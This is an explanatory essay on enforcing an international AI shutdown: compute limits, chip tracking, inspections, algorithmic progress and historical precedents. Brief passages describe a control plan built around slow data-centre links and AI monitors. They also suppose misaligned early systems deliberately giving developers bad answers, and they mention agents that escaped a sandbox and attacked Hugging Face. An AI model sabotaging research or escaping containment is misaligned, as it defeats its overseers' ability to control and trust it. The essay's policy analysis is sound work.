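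Enhancing embryos also raises serious ethical objections. Embryos cannot consent to an experiment whose effects they may pass on to their descendants. Parents or governments would be creating children partly to solve a problem left by earlier generations, and the children might not want to work on it. If only rich families or a few countries had access, enhancement could widen inequality. If governments tried to prevent this by making enhancement compulsory, they would be interfering with reproduction in a way that recalls twentieth-century eugenics programmes.

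These objections count more against requiring enhancement before a halt can end than against studying it. The polls offered enhancement only as an example, and other changes might serve as the condition instead. Kokotajlo suggests reliable lie detectors, better public reasoning, and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe before building them. Another participant in the discussion would be willing to wait a century, by which time relations between the United States and China might be as friendly as those between France and Germany are now.

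### Does safety research need frontier models?

Under a shutdown, alignment researchers would have no new frontier models to study. Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile then. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

This is a good argument against having stopped in 2023, but a weaker one against stopping now. Most written proposals would leave existing models in use, so researchers could keep working on them. If those models offer almost endless material to study, they could presumably keep researchers busy for years. The argument counts against a shutdown today only if the most important problems don't appear in existing models, or if researchers need more capable models to help them.

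The LessWrong commenter who objected to the wording of MIRI's report made the second point, that research needs more than time. Better AI assistants, more computing power, money and talented people also help, so ten years with weak models might achieve less than three with strong ones. Another commenter replied that an international body could grant extra computing power to a team that showed a particular experiment needed it. That commenter also expected companies to reach the limit of what is safe before any agreement took effect, so there would be nothing to gain from allowing more capable models at first.

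MIRI's researchers doubt that AI could do the alignment research itself. The first systems with human-level abilities might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and building more capable ones would increase the danger that the research is meant to remove. The early systems might also be misaligned, and could then deliberately give their developers bad answers.

The AI Futures Project proposes a course between a race and a shutdown. Thomas Larsen, a researcher there, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the group's scenario, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China first agree to monitor each other's data centres, then raise a shared limit on AI capability step by step. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant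 humans, and use those systems to work on alignment.

The plan relies on control, meaning precautions that should prevent harm even if an AI system is trying to cause it. The data centres' connections to the outside world would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices, AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor everything the models did, and people would review anything suspicious. Nobody expects these precautions to contain a superintelligence, so the plan can work only if some systems are capable enough to solve alignment and still weak enough to contain. Supporters of a shutdown often think that no such systems exist, because any AI able to do the hardest parts of the research would already be too dangerous.

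No experiment has settled this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a sandbox, but that sandbox was far less secure than the data centres in the scenario. The AI Futures Project isn't certain that its plan is best. *AI 2040* includes an alternative called Plan S, a shutdown of more than 25 years, and Kokotajlo says it might even be better than the main plan.

The difference between step-by-step approval and a shutdown is also smaller than it looks, because under the MIRI draft, governments could allow development to resume once they had good enough evidence of safety, and would then approve systems one at a time. The two sides disagree about what that evidence should be. Some supporters of gradual approval would allow the next step if developers showed they could contain the system, while MIRI wants researchers to first understand how to give it safe goals.

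Slowing down for even a year or two would also take more than companies have offered so far. Amodei proposes a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. According to a model by Lifland and colleagues, this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has agreed to try would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. These estimates are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, gaining even the one year that Amodei thinks would be valuable would require a much longer waiting period or other limits from governments.

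## How would a worldwide shutdown be enforced?

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Only a few factories can make them, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city. Governments could therefore try to enforce a shutdown by controlling the chips, much as they limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. The most detailed plan for this is the draft agreement that the MIRI Technical Governance Team released in November 2025 and later revised. Under this plan, a project as large as today's biggest data centres would be very hard to hide. Many of the plan's difficulties arise because a project just large enough to break the rules would be much easier to hide.

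### The first two members

If the United States stopped alone, the MIRI team expects that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let other countries continue, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The team's draft agreement therefore starts with the United States and China and aims to bring in nearly every other state. Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, but non-members could not buy them.

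The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. An inspectorate below it, called the Coalition Technical Body, would track chips, review training runs and propose changes to the rules. Either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the inspectorate's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

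Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not accept that it is a state. The MIRI team suggests copying the arrangement used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement that includes the United States.

### Limits on training and on chips

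The draft sets its main limits in FLOP, the number of calculations in a training run. The largest is 10²⁴, a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no need to report it |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

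These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The MIRI team deliberately set the limits below the frontier because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and better algorithms would make models trained at the limit more capable over time.

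A developer in the middle band would have to show the inspectorate its training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to approve the training run in writing, at the site. The run could use only methods on an approved list. The inspectorate could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

Existing models would stay in service. A separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving open-weight models much, since governments cannot recall them.

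The draft also limits how many chips anyone may keep without supervision. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had installed their equipment. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

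### What a hidden project would need

The two kinds of limit fit together, because the number of chips determines how long a forbidden run would take. The MIRI team assumes that an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second during training, which is half its top speed at the low numerical precision that suits such work. A thousand of them would perform 10¹⁸ a second. To reach the main threshold they would need:

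10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁸ = 10⁶ seconds, or just under 12 days

The table shows the same calculation for other clusters and for a run a thousand times larger (10²⁷ FLOP). The power figures assume about one kilowatt per chip, including cooling.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 28 hours | 3 years |
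| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 4 months | 320 years |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Anyone could keep up to 16 chips without declaring them. Sixteen chips would take two years to reach the main training threshold, which is slow enough to discourage most people. But the limit on post-training, which improves an existing model, is a tenth as large, so the same chips would reach it in 73 days. The post-training limit may be the easiest rule to break, and it matters because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training.

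Someone with a thousand hidden chips could exceed the main limit in under two weeks. With present algorithms, the result would probably resemble a good model from 2025, so the violation would not be catastrophic. To exceed the limit a thousandfold within a year would take tens of thousands of chips, and more in practice, because developers run many experiments besides the final training run.

### Following chips from the factory

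New chips are the easiest part to control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, tested where enforcement of such agreements would break down. They point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Inspectors would work at factories that make AI chips and follow each chip through testing, packaging and installation at a declared site. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so nobody could report chips as broken and then repair them in secret. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

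Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be enough today, because nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips. Thieves might still steal some chips in transit. China is also developing its own chip supply chain, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as Taiwanese ones.

### Finding chips already sold

Companies had bought millions of AI chips before anyone thought of registering them. Koopmanschap and Barten use counts by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had identified the locations of far fewer chips, only 15%, although it had looked only for large sites.

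The MIRI team proposes combining many sources to find AI chips. Governments would require owners to report their clusters, and would check these reports against the sales records of chip makers and server companies. They could also pay people to hand in chips, and have police pose as buyers to catch smugglers. The team estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records alone will miss many chips.

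Satellites can check these records without a country's permission, mostly by spotting a data centre's cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but must remove about 10 megawatts of heat, so its cooling towers or chillers are unusually large for the building. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one small test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better.

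Electricity records are of limited help in finding data centres, because paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. The MIRI team proposes inspecting any site with an unusual load, which might include checking every aluminium smelter for hidden computers.

These methods are probably enough for the largest sites but not for smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a government hid chips, nobody could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though one near the upper end would be hard to hide. According to the table above, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take three years on 10,000 chips and four months on 100,000. The hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out, provided inspectors kept new ones from reaching it.

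The MIRI draft also gives inconsistent deadlines for this search. Its legal text gives each member 120 days to find and move every cluster above the limit. In its appendix, clusters of more than 10,000 chips are expected to be registered on the first day and those of more than 100 by day 100, but the smallest can take two years. The appendix's timetable is more believable, since the team concedes that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

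### Inspections and informants

If intelligence suggested that a country had a hidden site, a member could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a place that the country's government has not declared. The government would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, other members could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it, so the owner would have trouble removing thousands of chips.

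A challenge inspection needs the consent of both members of the Executive Council, the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this by letting a simple majority of a 15-member council order an inspection. Five of those members are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The two-country council would probably be easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but each could veto inspections in the cases that would most worry the other.

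Members would also have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year on their territory. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the world has between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres of at least one megawatt, the power that a thousand chips would need. Twenty inspections a year would be enough to follow up good leads, but too few for random searches.

The MIRI team's plan depends on good leads from intelligence agencies and informants. American and Chinese agencies would keep spying on each other, and the inspectorate would pass them everything it learned. Informants would get legal protection, and asylum abroad for themselves and their families. Confidentiality agreements could not stop them from reporting a violation.

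A secret data centre with 10,000 chips needs electricians and engineers as well as researchers, and any of them might reveal it, especially if they thought the project could kill their families. A site with 100 chips might need only a handful of people, whom a government could choose for their loyalty. Offering whistleblowers asylum also helps only those who can get out of the country.

### Training across many small sites

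Someone could try to avoid detection by dividing a thousand chips among 63 sites, with up to 16 at each. Every site would stay within the limit on undeclared clusters and use only about as much power as 20 American homes. The chips would cost around $30 million at 2025 prices, which many companies and any government could afford.

Splitting a training run across several sites would still be illegal under the draft, which counts chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task, wherever they are. In practice, it would be hard to notice that the sites were working together. Ordinary training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but researchers have developed methods that need much less, so the sites could communicate over normal internet lines.

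The revised draft therefore limits memory as well as computing power. An undeclared cluster may have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Most training methods that need little communication between sites store a full copy of the model at every site, so limiting memory limits the size of the model that small sites can train together. The draft would also ban research into better ways of spreading training over many sites.

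That makes the scheme harder but does not prevent it, because small models can be capable and the methods researchers have already published will remain available. The risk that an employee reports the scheme may be enough to deter a small company, but the draft contains no strong measure against a government that owns the buildings and chooses the staff. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics chips out of their analysis, although people could use these for the same purpose.

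### When running a model is the danger

At declared sites, inspectors would know where the chips are but would still have to check how they are being used. Cameras would watch for tampering, and instruments would measure power, heat and data traffic. Operators would declare what work their chips were doing, and inspectors would rerun some of it to see whether the results matched.

Inspectors could also make training physically difficult by connecting groups of chips with slow cables. Running a finished model requires much less communication between chips than training one, so the chips could still answer customers' questions but could not train a large model efficiently. If inspectors still could not tell what a site was doing, the site would have to shut down. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes the declared sites secure, because cutting the power always works.

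These checks are convincing for pre-training but less so for post-training, much of which consists of having a model produce answers and then grading them. From outside, producing those answers looks a lot like serving customers.

A more serious problem is that a model can do forbidden work without any new training. The MIRI team's plan assumed that ordinary use of existing models would not bring superintelligence much closer, because they were not yet good enough at AI research. That was reasonable in August 2025, but by late 2026 METR was crediting AI with most of the acceleration in research at Anthropic. A company could therefore obey every limit on training while using thousands of copies of a permitted model to look for better algorithms.

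The research ban would make it illegal to use AI models for the banned research, but cameras and slow cables would not reveal it. Inspectors would need to know what people were asking the models to do, which would mean reading a great deal of private data or trusting software to read it. The MIRI team does not know how difficult this monitoring would be. It wanted governments to halt AI development before models could do such research, but models may already be able to.

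### Banning research

Better algorithms would defeat the training limits even if inspectors found every chip. The MIRI team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ in a little over six years, and the fixed limit would then allow it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design on which today's language models are based, may by itself have cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

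The inspectorate could lower its limits in response, and would test newly trained models to learn when to do so. But it could not keep lowering them for long. If it cut the limit on undeclared clusters by two-thirds every year, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two in two years. The inspectorate would soon have to monitor home computers, which the MIRI team thinks would be wrong even if it were possible.

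The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also bans work on better AI chips, which would let a hidden site do more with less electricity. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything in the banned categories. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

It would be difficult to separate restricted research from permitted research, because a method that speeds up the training of a medical model may also speed up the training of a chatbot. The draft leaves these decisions to a division of the inspectorate. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a workshop paper on how inspectors could check compliance, sets aside the question of which research to restrict.

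A ban on publishing AI research could also conflict with free speech. In 1979 the American government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such a ban is constitutional. The government would have a harder case with AI research, since so much of it is already public.

Inspectors would enforce the ban mainly by watching people. The MIRI team estimates that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds of them are essential to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. They would also check the training runs they approve for new methods, because a technique missing from the approved list would be evidence of forbidden research.

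A ban on AI research, enforced by monitoring researchers, could break up large teams, and most researchers would probably obey it. It would be much less effective against a few people working on a new idea with ordinary computers, which the MIRI team acknowledges is a hard case. Small groups can test an idea without coming near the training limits, and inspectors might not know who they are. Monitoring also works less well when AI does part of the research, because one employee with a permitted model could replace many of the colleagues who might have reported the project.

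Secrecy would still slow such a group down, because its members could not publish, recruit openly or test their ideas on a large cluster. That could delay progress a great deal, but the ban cannot guarantee that better algorithms won't eventually make the training limits ineffective.

### Sanctions and force

A member country that suspected another of cheating would first file a complaint. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

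A secret site with 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before the 36 hours were over. But the most serious violations would take longer. If a government openly took over a declared data centre with 100,000 chips and expelled the inspectors, it would pass the legal limit in three hours but would need four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so other countries would have some time to act. They would have far more time if members had destroyed their AI chips and closed the factories when the agreement began, since rebuilding could take a decade or more. The MIRI team decided against this because it would also end the permitted uses of AI.

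If sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council failed, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. A country could act on its own if it had "credible evidence", and the council would review the action afterwards. The country would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and it could not keep any territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

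The same measures would apply to countries that had never joined, but members would first refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors would monitor its use, but members could cut off that access too.

The threat of force is credible against a small country. Few governments could build a frontier AI project without imported chips. The MIRI team cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent for using force. The draft justifies such attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, though international lawyers disagree about whether that covers attacking a threat that is still developing.

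Force is much less credible against the two founding members, the United States and China. Each has nuclear weapons, and since the council acts only by consensus, each could block a finding that it had broken the rules. In practice, they would have to deter each other by threatening to resume their own AI development or to attack. If the evidence turned out to be wrong, an attack could kill far more people than it saved. For example, a steady 10-megawatt load in a plain building could come from a secret AI project or from cryptocurrency mining. The draft does not define credible evidence, which seems to be its most dangerous gap.

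### The 2023 treaty

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a shorter and simpler agreement. It would also prohibit AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, and would regulate any above 10²¹. A single H100 would pass the lower threshold in about 12 days at the speed assumed above. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits.

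Miotti's ban is stricter than the MIRI draft in one way. It covers possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them, and it has no exception for older systems. If governments adopted it unchanged today, companies would have to switch off most of the leading models, and anyone with a copy of a large open-weight model would have to delete it.

The treaty's enforcement is much weaker. Governments would report their own large stocks of chips and promise to negotiate inspections and an international agency later. They would report suspected violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. The treaty contains no general ban on research, so it would depend on lowering the limits as algorithms improved. It also defines FLOP as calculations with 32-bit numbers, although developers now do most training with shorter numbers, and a company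 could argue that those calculations don't count. The MIRI draft closes this loophole by counting calculations with numbers of any length.

The 2023 treaty would require each government to show at regular intervals that it could quickly stop a training run or withdraw a dangerous model from the internet. These drills would be useful because they would reveal whether officials know whom to call and whether the company can do what they ask.

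Later proposals disagree on where to set the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten list four from 2025, with prohibitions that start between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. One of those at 10²⁷ is *A Narrow Path*. Miotti is also its first author, so his limit rose a thousandfold in two years, even though his treaty expected limits to fall. A limit of 10²⁷ would be much easier to enforce than a lower one, because only a very large site could exceed it in a reasonable time. It would also allow far more capable models, which would defeat the purpose for anyone who thinks those models are already too dangerous.

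### What could start now

Governments could begin much of this work without a treaty. The MIRI team recommends that they locate AI chips, study smuggling routes and set up a hotline between American and Chinese officials. They could also protect whistleblowers and practise verification with satellite images. Most of this would be useful even if no shutdown followed, since enforcing export controls or investigating an accident also requires knowing who has the chips.

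Before agreeing to any limit, the United States and China could tell each other about their largest data centres and give notice of big training runs. Early action matters most for tracking chips, because every unrecorded sale adds to the chips that inspectors would have to find later.

The main missing technology is a chip whose past activity a distrustful foreign government could verify. The MIRI team relies on an estimate that a version able to withstand tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready within months. Fitting existing chips with new equipment could then take another year or two. Inspectors also need better ways to check a company's work without seeing its trade secrets or customers' data.

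An agreement could start before these tools were ready, with inspectors living near the data centres and checking the chips in person. Under the draft, inspectors would cut the power wherever they could not be sure what the chips were doing, and customers would lose AI services that the agreement was supposed to preserve.

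## Could a shutdown last for decades, and what would happen when it ended?

A three-year halt could keep the limits it started with, and many of the officials who negotiated it would still be around to enforce them. Over thirty years, the United States would hold at least seven presidential elections, nearly all the chips in use at the start would wear out, and researchers would have time to find ways to train AI with much less compute. These more efficient training methods are the hardest of the changes to plan for, because they weaken any limit on compute even if every country obeys the rules.

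### How a fixed limit erodes

Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, the rate that Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated in 2024. Ten years contain 15 periods of eight months, so the compute needed would fall by a factor of:

2¹⁵ = 32,768

A government that began with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to lower it to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to keep the same abilities out of reach. A single H100 chip could do that many calculations in eight and a half hours.

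Recent estimates mostly show faster progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, halving about every three and a half months, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute. Estimates vary so much because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use, and because models soon become too capable for the tests researchers use to compare them.

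The table shows how far a limit would have to fall at four rates. The two slower ones are hypothetical.

| Compute needed halves every | Fall after 3 years | Fall after 10 years | Fall after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 1,000 times | 10 billion times | 10³⁰ times |
| 8 months | 23 times | 33,000 times | 35 trillion times |
| 2 years | 3 times | 32 times | 33,000 times |
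| 5 years | 1.5 times | 4 times | 64 times |

The rate in the first row can't continue for long. After ten years at that rate, a single H100 could train a model in about ten seconds that would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. But even the rate in the third row would make a thirty-year shutdown very hard to maintain.

Governments can gain time by setting the limit well below the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The MIRI draft's limit is a hundredth of that. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell tenfold each year, someone could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model within the limit after two years. If it halved only every five years, matching that model would take 33 years. So a fixed limit at this level could keep such models out of reach for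 three decades only if algorithms improved at less than a tenth of the speed Epoch AI estimates.

Cheaper hardware would make violations more affordable too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, or nearly fourteenfold in ten years. At that rate, the computing power of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $36,000 in 2035. The MIRI draft would ban research into better AI chips to prevent this.

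Governments could instead limit what training achieves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers could not evade such a limit by using a better algorithm, because that would also lower the loss. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, yet they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137, so a limit on loss could have stopped it while allowing the more capable o3. Inspectors also can't measure the loss of a model they don't know about.

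### Would a halt slow the erosion?

A halt would almost certainly slow algorithmic progress, because researchers measured the rates above while companies were training ever larger models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared a modern transformer with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some of the apparent progress may therefore come from a few old discoveries that help more as training compute grows, and a cap on training would stop those gains from growing. The evidence is thin, because their experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and they extrapolated the results to 10²³.

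Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, kept compute fixed, which is closer to the conditions of a halt. They combined the published training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of each year, and trained models on up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain was 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. That is much slower than tenfold, but the estimate leaves out post-training and anything companies kept secret.

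It is also a problem for a ban on research, because most of the gain came from data, and collecting and cleaning text looks much less like forbidden research than designing a new kind of model does. Models left in service during a shutdown could also write training data for new ones.

AI that does research could speed up the erosion. Stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reports that METR is confident the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and that METR thinks AI may account for about 80% of it. So a cap on compute alone would not undo the acceleration. OpenAI thinks many rapid advances in pretraining are conceivable as soon as 2027, like those AI has already brought to mathematics. If that happened before a shutdown began, the limits would have to start much lower.

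Nobody can withdraw a training method once it is widely known. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, therefore classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett also considers the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. The top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and no developer can prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy.

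### What builds up during a halt

Overhang is the unused capacity that accumulates during a halt: chips nobody may use for large training runs, methods nobody may try at full scale, and data nobody may train on. Suppose governments banned large training runs for three years and restricted nothing else. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If companies kept adding chips at that pace and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the first training run after the halt could be more powerful than the last one before it by a factor of:

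5³ × 3³ = 125 × 27 = 3,375

After a halt, companies might make all the delayed progress at once. Without one, they would have made it sooner but in several steps, and people could have studied the models released along the way.

This was one of the main objections to a pause in 2023. That February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that building advanced AI early would make progress more gradual because less unused compute would have piled up. OpenAI's enormous chip purchases have since weakened that argument. In September 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose predicted in a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum that a sudden jump would follow a pause. Both arguments apply to a halt like the one above, in which only training stops.

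The 2025 MIRI draft also restricts research and tracks chips. Suppose rules like these kept the number of chips constant and slowed algorithmic progress, so that the compute needed for a given capability halved only every five years. Effective compute would then grow only 64-fold in thirty years, and a strict thirty-year halt would leave a much smaller overhang than a loose three-year one.

However, the draft would let the number of chips grow. Monitored factories could keep making existing designs, and data centres could fill up with chips that serve customers. If governments lifted the limits, operators could use those chips for training as soon as they had replaced the slow cables between them. To prevent a jump, governments would have to cap chip production as well, or raise the training limit gradually, perhaps threefold at a time with a year of testing after each increase. Governments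 could raise the limit gradually only if they ended the halt deliberately. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use the whole overhang immediately.

OpenAI's recent history may be a small example of overhang. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss of the company's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. gw, a pseudonymous LessWrong member, suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to unused computing power. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. OpenAI itself credits long-term investment in research and compute more than automation, which fits gw's explanation. But OpenAI kept doing research and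 adding chips throughout those two years, so its experience is a warning more about loose halts than strict ones.

### Four earlier prohibitions

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies before. The table compares two treaties with the limits on recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have joined from different organisms) and the bans on cloning people. Scientists agreed on the DNA limits at Asilomar, a conference centre in California.

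| Prohibition | What it forbids | Who checks | How long it has held | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Nuclear weapons for every member except five recognised nuclear powers | International inspectors, who account for uranium and plutonium | 56 years for most members | Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons | Nobody; it has no inspectorate | 51 years on paper | The Soviet Union, from the start |
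| Asilomar limits, 1975 | The riskiest recombinant DNA experiments; others needed special containment | Funding agencies and university committees | About five years before major relaxation | A few laboratories, in minor ways |
| Bans on human cloning, from the late 1990s | Creating a cloned baby, in dozens of countries | Police and medical regulators | Nearly 30 years | No confirmed case |

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries also relied on an ally's weapons for protection. Three of the nine (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

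During the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Governments then agreed on stronger inspection powers, though each country could choose whether to accept them.

Technical progress has also made the nuclear treaty harder to enforce. Early plants for enriching uranium were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity. Centrifuges do the same work in much smaller buildings with a small fraction of the power, so they are easier to hide. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan built a network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The treaty survived partly because centrifuges are still hard to build and run, and because they improved over decades, much more slowly than AI algorithms have.

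The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent for a shutdown. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and, at around the same time, greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but could not demand an inspection, and they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

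This case is also a reason not to rely heavily on whistleblowers. Thousands of people knew enough to expose the Soviet programme, but a police state kept nearly all of them quiet for more than fifteen years. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. An inspectorate might have corrected that belief as well as detecting the Soviet cheating.

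The Asilomar limits are the best evidence that scientists can stop and start again safely. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain gene-splicing experiments, and the suspension lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference replaced it with graded safety rules. Most laboratories complied, although in 1977 researchers racing to clone the insulin gene in San Francisco used a piece of DNA that the authorities had not yet certified. The authorities relaxed the rules within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen and experiments suggested that the risks were lower than expected. By then companies also wanted to use the technique. But biologists could test for the dangers they feared with weakened bacteria in sealed rooms, and AI developers have no equally convincing way to test a superintelligence.

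Bans on human cloning have lasted with very little inspection, mostly because few people want to break them. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried the same with people would risk many miscarriages and sick children for a very small market. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never produced evidence. Weak enforcement can still fail against one determined person, as it did with the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who revealed in 2018 that he had broken similar rules against editing the genes of embryos that would become children.

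### How AI compares

The bans that lasted did so for different reasons. The nuclear treaty held partly because there were few suppliers and the facilities were large, and the bans on cloning held partly because cloning wasn't profitable.

A shutdown would currently be easier to enforce because advanced chips depend on only a few suppliers, even fewer than nuclear fuel does. Barnett recommends export controls to keep it that way. But thirty years is long enough for other countries to build their own chip factories, as China is already trying to do. Algorithms also don't need a supplier, since anyone can copy them.

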